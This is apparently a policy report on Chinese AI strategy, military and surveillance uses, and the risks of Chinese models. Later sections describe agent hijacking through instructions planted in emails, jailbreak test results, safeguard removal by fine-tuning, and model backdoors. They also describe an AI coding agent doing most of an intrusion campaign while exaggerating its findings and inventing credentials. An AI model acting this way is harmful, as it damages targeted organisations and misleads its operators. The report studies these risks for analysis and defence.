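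A more important sign came in mid-November 2026, when the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that pursues goals contrary to human expectations and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and the article doesn't call for a slowdown. But it weakens the argument, plausible in 2025, that people close to power in Beijing regard superintelligence as too remote to matter. Officials who take superintelligence seriously might become more cautious, or they might decide that China has to build it first.

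China has wanted a strong semiconductor industry for decades, but Chan says that American controls on Huawei and then on AI chips turned this ambition into an urgent effort to make nearly everything at home. Beijing could react in the same way if it became convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence.

### Safety rules and institutions

Chinese companies already face more rules on AI services than most American companies do. The Chinese internet regulator has introduced or proposed rules that restrict deepfakes, require labels on AI-generated content and govern chatbots that imitate people. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023. Geopolitical Monitor, a critical source, argues that the main purpose of the existing rules is to protect the Party's control, since companies must also promote "core socialist values" and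 block content that harms the national image. The rules can also protect the public, since a label on a deepfake helps ordinary viewers as well as the government.

The Party's most immediate fear seems to be political. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned publicly that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China". But VandeHei goes too far in concluding that Beijing isn't much concerned about rogue AI that could end humanity, even leaving aside the *Qiushi* article, which came two months later. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks and that China needs early-warning and emergency-response systems for them. In September 2025 the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

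These warnings have led to fewer obligations than the political concerns have. Experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but it has no testing role of its own. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

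Several members test models themselves, sometimes for risks that Western testers also look for, such as whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and his co-authors found the quality of some of this work unclear. They think that the association's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs the association mainly to have a voice in international discussions. In mid-2025 they saw no binding safety requirements for frontier models.

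Singer and colleagues expected the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 to show whether the association had much influence at home. Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan there for global AI governance that called for international cooperation and common technical standards. The plan gave Chinese safety experts more to discuss with foreigners, but its call for global standards doesn't require any Chinese company to test its models. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", although China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail.

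The laboratories' behaviour seems to reflect which rules are enforced. DeepSeek's R1 refused to answer some questions about Taiwan, yet it blocked none of the harmful prompts in one study soon after its release. R1 came out before the 2025 framework, so these results can't show whether the framework has changed anything. The framework's warning about weapons is also in tension with the government's support for open-weight models, because once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor the government can take back a dangerous capability.

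### What would a drive for superintelligence look like?

A state drive for superintelligence would need an enormous amount of compute under one organisation's control, but Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise it. China is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity from public and private data centres, but such a network can serve many users, whereas a superintelligence project would reserve most of the capacity for one. RAND also calls the current allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient, which seems inconsistent with a single national effort.

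If Beijing put two-thirds of China's compute into one project, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, Alibaba, ByteDance and the other developers would lose most of their chips. Outsiders would probably notice, because their new models would arrive late or not at all. But delays alone wouldn't prove that Beijing had diverted the chips, since a chip shortage can also cause them, as one reportedly did at Zhipu in the autumn of 2026.

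A closed national project would also involve secrecy, but most leading Chinese laboratories now publish their model weights and technical reports, with the government's encouragement. A government that expected its best model to bring world dominance would be unlikely to let Americans download it. However, a follower gives up relatively little by publishing, because the leader already has something better. Continued publication is therefore only modest evidence that China isn't racing. A sudden end to it, especially at several companies at once, would be a strong warning that it is.

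No publicly known official Chinese document sets a deadline and a budget for general AI, or puts one ministry or company in charge of building it. A future document that did would go far beyond the Five-Year Plan's promise to "explore" the subject.

China clearly has a crash programme under way only in semiconductors, and Chan himself compares it to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90% or more of the market before 2023. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML now sells, though commercial use is probably years away. The chip programme is consistent with either a superintelligence project or a plan to put AI into 90% of the economy, since both would need all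 of this.

As of late 2026, there is no visible sign of a Chinese state drive for superintelligence. A small secret project could exist, but one that rivalled the American frontier would need so many chips that it would be hard to hide. The warning might still come late, because Beijing could take over data centres that Chinese companies already use instead of building new ones. On a visit to the technology park outside Beijing in February, Xi told entrepreneurs and officials that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.

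## How do the Chinese military and security services use AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use AI that falls short of superintelligence, and it is already testing ordinary commercial models. The public evidence of AI use is strongest for surveillance, weaker for hacking and weakest for combat.

| Strength of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Documented use | Tracking of Uyghurs in Xinjiang; police paperwork; hacking with Claude, on Anthropic's word |
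| Documented purchase or research | DeepSeek and other models for intelligence work, planning, drones and propaganda |
| Stated ambition | AI support for commanders throughout the armed forces |
| Inference | That better models would help China win a war |

### What the PLA means by "intelligentization"

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation brought in modern machinery, informatisation links forces through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the PLA is now working on the last two together. It wants to collect huge amounts of data and use AI to decide faster and strike more precisely. PLA theorists expect to win by paralysing an opponent's sensors, communications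 and command posts, and they want AI to help find the weak points.

Views within the Chinese military differ on how much to leave to machines. In August 2026 a major general who heads a PLA engineering university proposed using AI to automate decisions in real time, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. The PLA's newspaper is more cautious. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for key phrases. Articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while all articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The share containing this reassurance therefore grew from about 5% to 6%. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, so the count shows the official position and not what officers believe.

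Lim suspects that President Xi Jinping wants AI partly because he distrusts his generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Probasco and colleagues say that the PLA hopes decision-support software will make up for weak officers. But the United States, Israel and Ukraine use such software too, so neither distrust nor weak officers is needed to explain China's interest in it.

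AI may also do little to correct bad advice. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

### What the procurement records show

The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests so that civilian companies can bid. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events from news reports, tools to detect American ships and submarines, and programs to make and spot deepfakes. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons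 systems.

DeepSeek's models appear in many of the newer documents. A Reuters investigation, published by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of DeepSeek documents over six months. By comparison, the PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months.

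The requests cover a wide range of work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one for a DeepSeek system that would translate documents, extract key facts and analyse flight paths. Another was for software to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for "psychological attack" and propaganda. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network for training hackers. PLA researchers have complained that the armed forces lack people with the language skills to write convincing foreign propaganda, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Language models could make up for this shortage cheaply.

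Contract awards are better evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA found a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which 1,222 won only one, a pattern consistent with the PLA trying things out. The awards also suggest that military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces, is partly working. Newer suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state companies and institutes with old military ties made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners.

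Patents show what Chinese researchers are working on, though an inventor can patent something that doesn't work. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise targets, track them and fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small enemy drones.

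Some of this work relies on American technology. Reuters identified 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips pose no security concern. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100s to do research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Qwen model. The DeepSeek model was probably one built on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thinks it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence firms have adapted foreign models for intelligence work.

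Export controls can hardly stop a laboratory from getting 16 chips. McFaul and Bresnick argue that controls can still hold the PLA back by slowing the commercial developers whose models it uses. That is plausible for tasks that need the best model available, but a 70-billion-parameter model from early 2025 is enough for some of the work the PLA wants to do.

### Does any of it work?

Chinese claims about performance are hard to check and sometimes implausible. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison also implies that the human team would spend about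 17 seconds on each scenario, too little for serious planning, and the system's speed doesn't show whether its assessments were good.

PLA researchers also have doubts. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some wrote in military journals that DeepSeek's R1 was too big for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments. But R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so either the researchers or Jamestown misunderstood the models. Defence institutes also complained of unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

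The documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but Probasco and colleagues say they don't show whether it got working products or adopted them. The documents also leave out classified programmes, which may be more advanced. Outsiders can't easily check the quotations, because the originals are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually.

### How Chinese strategists see the American lead

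Chinese military writers mostly describe China as behind the United States in military AI, though American politicians often speak as if China were about to take the lead. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese academic articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contained both "intelligent" and "military". Ninety of them mentioned the United States, and its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined.

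Chinese interest grew rapidly in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced a strategy to preserve its advantage with new technology and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, one of its authors, wrote elsewhere that a country could catch up on mechanization by buying equipment, and on informatization given time. He wrote that it might never catch up on intelligentization, because a war might not leave it enough time.

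The articles treat the United States as both a rival and a model to copy, and their authors usually want China to catch up with it, not overtake it. The articles don't represent official policy, and many of the authors work for military institutes or defence companies, which have a reason to stress how far behind China is when they want funding. The sample also ends in 2022, before DeepSeek existed. Still, it suggests that fear of falling behind has driven military AI on both sides. A few authors were sceptical, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

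### Hacking with American models

Chinese state hackers were a serious threat before they had useful AI. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) attributes to China both Volt Typhoon, which infiltrated American infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which spied on telecommunications companies. Its account of these campaigns doesn't mention AI.

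Most known cases of Chinese groups using AI involved American models. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said that two groups linked to the Chinese state had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and coding help. In November 2025 Google reported that Chinese hackers had used Gemini for similar tasks.

The case Anthropic disclosed the same month went much further. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

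Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence" but published little of its evidence. Independent security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces others would need to recognise the attackers, and some doubted that Claude had been as autonomous as the company said. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as unsupported. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a model can carry out most of the steps in an operation while people make the few difficult choices. Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

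Anthropic gains from warnings about China, since it wants tighter export controls, and from publicity about Claude's abilities. But it was embarrassing to admit that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the company is unlikely to have made up the basic facts. The link to the Chinese state is less certain than the misuse of Claude, because Anthropic could see what the accounts did but had to infer who was behind them.

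In February 2026 OpenAI said that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to keep notes on a covert campaign to intimidate the Chinese government's critics abroad. This is evidence that the security services are interested in American models, but the public cases probably understate the use of Chinese ones. American companies can see what people do with their models, whereas no outsider can monitor a Chinese group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

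### Surveillance at home and abroad

The best-documented use of such technology for repression in China is in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with it, and found that it flagged people for investigation for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

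Leaked government documents, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later that year, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training" and placing another 706 in criminal detention. China described the camps as vocational training to prevent terrorism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

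According to Human Rights Watch, much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules. China therefore carried out mass detention with technology far less capable than today's models, and denying it the best models would not have prevented the detentions. Better models could still make surveillance cheaper by reading messages and reports that police have no time to read. In October 2025 OpenAI said that a user probably linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had built the system.

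Police elsewhere in China are experimenting with DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in video and to combine information about cases, but the Jamestown Foundation says that most such projects are still pilots and that officers mainly use the model to draft documents. Beijing seems to want more AI surveillance, and a guide translated by CSET urges Chinese governments to use AI models for this purpose. In one request, the PLA asked for software to score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on, though Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether such requests were aimed at the PLA's own staff or at others.

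Economists have found some evidence that this kind of surveillance works. Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that later protests were smaller in places that had bought more.

Censors are also adopting language models. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples that seemed designed to train a model to flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. The dataset's makers are unknown. A model trained on it could catch criticism that avoids the banned keywords older filters rely on.

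The Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries using AI surveillance technology from Chinese suppliers in 2019, compared with 32 using American technology. A sale doesn't prove abuse, since many cities buy cameras to deal with crime and traffic. But a Wall Street Journal investigation in 2019 reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Beraja, Yang and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly after unrest. A lead in language models makes little difference to these exports, which were mostly cameras, networks and recognition software.

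### Does a better model make a stronger army?

Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that American military predominance now comes from the country's lead in AI models, because the Pentagon builds its most advanced systems on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CNAS cites Claude's role in selecting targets in Iran as proof that AI can quickly become an operational advantage. That episode showed speed, but it did not show whether the targets were the right ones. Iran is also a much weaker opponent than China.

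Others think a lead in AI is only loosely connected to military advantage. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (Lohn, 2026) argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a country has a plan for turning capability into victory. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, treats bringing AI into national security organisations as a separate race from inventing it. Even Chhabra, whose employer, Anthropic, has an interest in stressing the importance of frontier models, told the Senate that America could lead in models and still lose its strategic advantage by adopting them too slowly.

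Elbaum agrees that an army must also integrate, test and deploy a model before it gains anything. The time this takes can cancel out a lead:

lead in the field = lead in models − extra time the leader needs to deploy them

Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, and that the Pentagon takes 18 months to put a new model into service while the PLA takes 12. The American lead in the field would then be only one month. If the Pentagon took 20 months, the PLA would be ahead by one. Nobody outside the two militaries knows the real numbers. The PLA's deadlines of three to six months are for delivering small projects, many of them probably prototypes, and don't show how long it takes to equip an army. The Pentagon can also move fast when the task is simple. In December 2025 it began offering Gemini to millions of staff, though mostly for everyday work.

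CNAS lists several obstacles that slow military adoption however good the model is. Large models need more power than most weapons can carry, and a weapon that relies on a distant data centre may get its answer too late or lose its connection to jamming. Commanders also have to learn when to trust the software, and somebody has to take responsibility when it fails. CNAS considers these to be engineering and organisational problems that both countries can overcome. It also judges that Chinese models are already good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, so the PLA can start learning to use them without waiting for frontier models.

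China's advantages in deployment could outweigh an American lead of a few months in models. Chhabra says China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that it can build more than 200 times as much shipping. If the most useful military AI turns out to be a small model in a very large number of drones, manufacturing capacity will matter more than having the most advanced model.

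The PLA's main handicap may be its personnel. The Pentagon thinks the purges very likely risk disrupting operations in the short term, though they could leave a more capable force later. American officers have used frontier models in a war, whereas the PLA has to learn mostly from exercises and simulations. It also has few experienced commanders left at the top to judge the results.

A lead of six or seven months is probably worth most in hacking and intelligence analysis. Both are done on ordinary computers, so staff can start using a better model almost as soon as they get it. In hacking, the side with the better model can also find and repair flaws in its own software before the other side's models can exploit them. For this kind of reason, Elbaum wants the Pentagon to negotiate exclusive early access to the most important models, since a recent executive order gives the government at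 most 30 days with them before public release.

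## What risks do Chinese models carry for their users and for others?

A Chinese model can do harm even if the Chinese state is not involved. It can harm the company that uses it by obeying a stranger's instructions, and people who have never used it by readily helping criminals. Much of the best evidence on both risks comes from CAISI, which tests Chinese models for safety as well as ability.

### How DeepSeek's models compared with American ones

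In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). In one test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

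CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could take over an AI agent. For example, an agent summarising your email might read a message that contains an instruction to send your passwords to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

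The twelvefold ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. It also depends on which attacks and models are tested. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank CNAS, cites a comparison in which 77% of attacks of this kind succeeded against R1 and 27% against OpenAI's older o1-preview, a gap of less than threefold.

CAISI had a stake in the results. President Trump had told it in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But several security companies also found DeepSeek's models vulnerable to jailbreaks that no longer worked on the leading American ones, so the weakness was probably real.

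Not all Chinese models are easy to hijack, however. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. For each situation, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them hijacked the model. When CAISI then used software that kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

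GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software and didn't mention a criminal purpose. Criminals can leave out their motive, but security professionals also build such attacks for legitimate reasons, so a model that always refused would be less useful to defenders.

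In these safety tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models without any. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads a Chinese model and adds no protection of its own, but less fair as a measure of how well the developers trained their models, because some of the American advantage may come from the filters.

### Kimi K3 as a hacker

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well K3, a more capable Chinese model, could attack computer systems when asked. In one test, K3 received 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and had to turn each into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the best American models achieved it on an average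 of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a test the British institute had used on earlier models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the filters on, so the results overstate how much they could help an ordinary criminal. K3's results don't overstate this, because anyone who runs its weights can use it as the testers did. A weaker model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses or reports the user. Filters sometimes fail, though, as they did when hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations.

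K3 averaged 17 steps, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried seven times would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. One success in ten is too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network contained a deliberate way in. It also had no defenders, whereas a real network might have some who would notice the failed attempts. But repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

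In June, Remler predicted that Chinese models might be able to carry out complex attacks without human guidance sometime in 2026. K3's one success a month later partly supports his prediction. He also writes that R1, an older model, matched GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 in hacking ability but refused harmful requests less than half as often. R1 can't have matched Opus 4.5's ability, since CAISI found that R1 solved 17% of the tasks on the hacking benchmark Cybench, while Opus 4, a predecessor of Opus 4.5, solved 47%.

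### Why published weights change the risk

Because the developer of a closed model controls access, it can watch for suspicious requests, ban the people who make them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control and can't recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also points out that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore protects the public much less once its weights are available.

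AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. But AISI warned that its July estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag didn't predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that came in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

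None of this depends on the developer's nationality. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia publish the weights of some models too, and they can't recall those either. Chinese developers matter more here only because they make nearly all the best open models. The main concerns apply to different groups of models:

| Concern | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Any open-weight model |
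| Criminals can run the model without anyone watching | Any open-weight model |
| An outsider can hijack an agent or jailbreak the model | Any model, though DeepSeek's did much worse than American ones in 2025 |
| The model repeats the Chinese government's claims | Mainly Chinese models, open or closed |
| Chinese authorities can demand users' data | Services run by Chinese companies, but not copies on a user's own computers |

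### Biological weapons

The evidence that Chinese models could help someone make a biological weapon is much thinner than the evidence on hacking. Remler's main figure is R1's score of 38.6% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where the human average was 22.6%. He concludes that R1 can troubleshoot laboratory procedures better than trained virologists. But the test covers only written answers, and making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. The most rigorous studies of how much AI helps with the whole process have left out Chinese models, as Remler complains.

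Remler's evidence on safeguards is stronger. On a benchmark of harmful biological questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6% when the company moved to models that reason before answering. The rate for ByteDance's Doubao models fell from 96% to 7%. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem, and Remler infers that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores. They may instead have been fixing a fault they hadn't noticed before. Either way, public testing seems to have led to the fixes, although these can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

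Remler goes too far when he writes that Chinese developers have done "nothing" to address biological risks, since he notes in the same report that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biological questions at high rates. He also says that no Chinese technical paper on a model mentions testing for these risks. That may be true of the companies' papers, but the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published an assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It covers biological and chemical risks, hacking, strategic deception and four other areas, and sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger.

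CAISI's newer results fall between these two accounts. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows how readily the model answered, not how useful its answers would be. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is partly a response to the worldwide spread of open models and introduces a system for grading AI risks. The framework isn't binding, so a company can release a model that doesn't meet it.

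### Political bias in the weights

Chinese models also give answers that suit the Chinese government, as its rules on "core socialist values" require. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and measured the percentage of the Party's talking points that appeared in the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3%, and R1-0528, released four months later, scored 25.7%. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the bias was in the weights and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

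The evidence doesn't support Remler's conclusion that the bias deepens with every new model. In a later test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about 26% in Chinese, almost the same as R1-0528, which was then about six months old. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B scored only about 14%. Kimi's score was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A Western company using Kimi in English would therefore see much less of this bias than someone using it in Chinese, including in the West.

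Bias can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike found that when a prompt mentioned topics the Party considers sensitive, R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. This could be deliberate sabotage, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics. Remler discusses techniques for hiding backdoors in AI models, and backdoors that American officials reported in Huawei's equipment. This is evidence that a Chinese language model could contain a deliberate backdoor, not that any does.

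### Who uses Chinese models, and what they save

Many American companies now use Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its popular coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

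Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of use on OpenRouter in July, and 41.4% of downloads of generative models on Hugging Face, five percentage points more than American models. These figures come from a Bloomberg Businessweek article published by Mexico's El Financiero. They overstate China's share of the whole market, because OpenRouter is especially popular with start-ups and many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Outside China, Chinese apps are still well behind American ones among consumers.

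For the same article, Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, but the costs varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Cost of the website |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |

Kimi K3 cost about a quarter as much as Fable 5 but nearly three times as much as OpenAI's budget model, and Alibaba's model was only slightly cheaper than OpenAI's. In CAISI's 2025 tests, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Savings can therefore depend as much on choosing a budget model as on choosing a Chinese one.

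The savings from using Chinese models can still be large. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that automates office work, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its AI work to a model from MiniMax. It kept Anthropic's models for tasks that customers needed done immediately. Its founder said he would simply use Anthropic if cost didn't matter.

Chinese prices may not stay this low. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence sees no clear way for any of the Chinese laboratories to become profitable. If they raise their prices, customers who rely on their online services will have to pay more or switch. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it for the cost of the computers.

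### Running a model at home or sending data to China

Whether users download a Chinese model or reach it through a Chinese online service matters more for privacy than which Chinese model they choose. When a company uses a service hosted in China, its data passes through Chinese infrastructure, and Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. Storing the data in another country doesn't fully protect it, because the leading Chinese developers reserve the right to share data within the company and say they will comply with lawful government requests. Users of an online service also can't verify which model is answering or whether the provider has altered the replies.

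A Chinese model running on the user's own computers sends nothing to its developer. The same is largely true when an American cloud company runs the model, although the customer then has to trust that company. Airbnb says all its Chinese models are open and run only through approved providers based in the United States. Polsia also keeps its MiniMax model on American servers.

Local hosting doesn't remove political bias or make an agent harder to hijack. The cloud companies could test for such problems, but Remler found that only Microsoft claimed to have rigorously tested a Chinese model before offering it. He also says users can't always tell which model they are using. Programmers discovered that two American coding tools ran on Zhipu's models when Chinese characters turned up in their code.

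Remler also worries about dependence. A ministry that has trained its staff and adapted its software to one model might need years to change models, while a start-up can do so with modest effort. This concern is reasonable for large organisations, but it applies to American models too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, and one stayed unavailable abroad for almost three weeks, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Neither government can switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded.

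China could cut off future versions, however. In July the commerce ministry discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including a ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on some advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the technical thresholds, such as a training run of 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models. Kimi K3, which ranked third on its release, would have met the last threshold.

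The draft rules exempt access through websites, apps and other online services. If China adopts them in this form, foreigners could still send their data to the best Chinese models but might no longer be able to download them, which is the safer way to use them. The rules could therefore worsen privacy, but they could also reduce misuse, because criminals would lose access to new weights too.

### Should the United States ban them?

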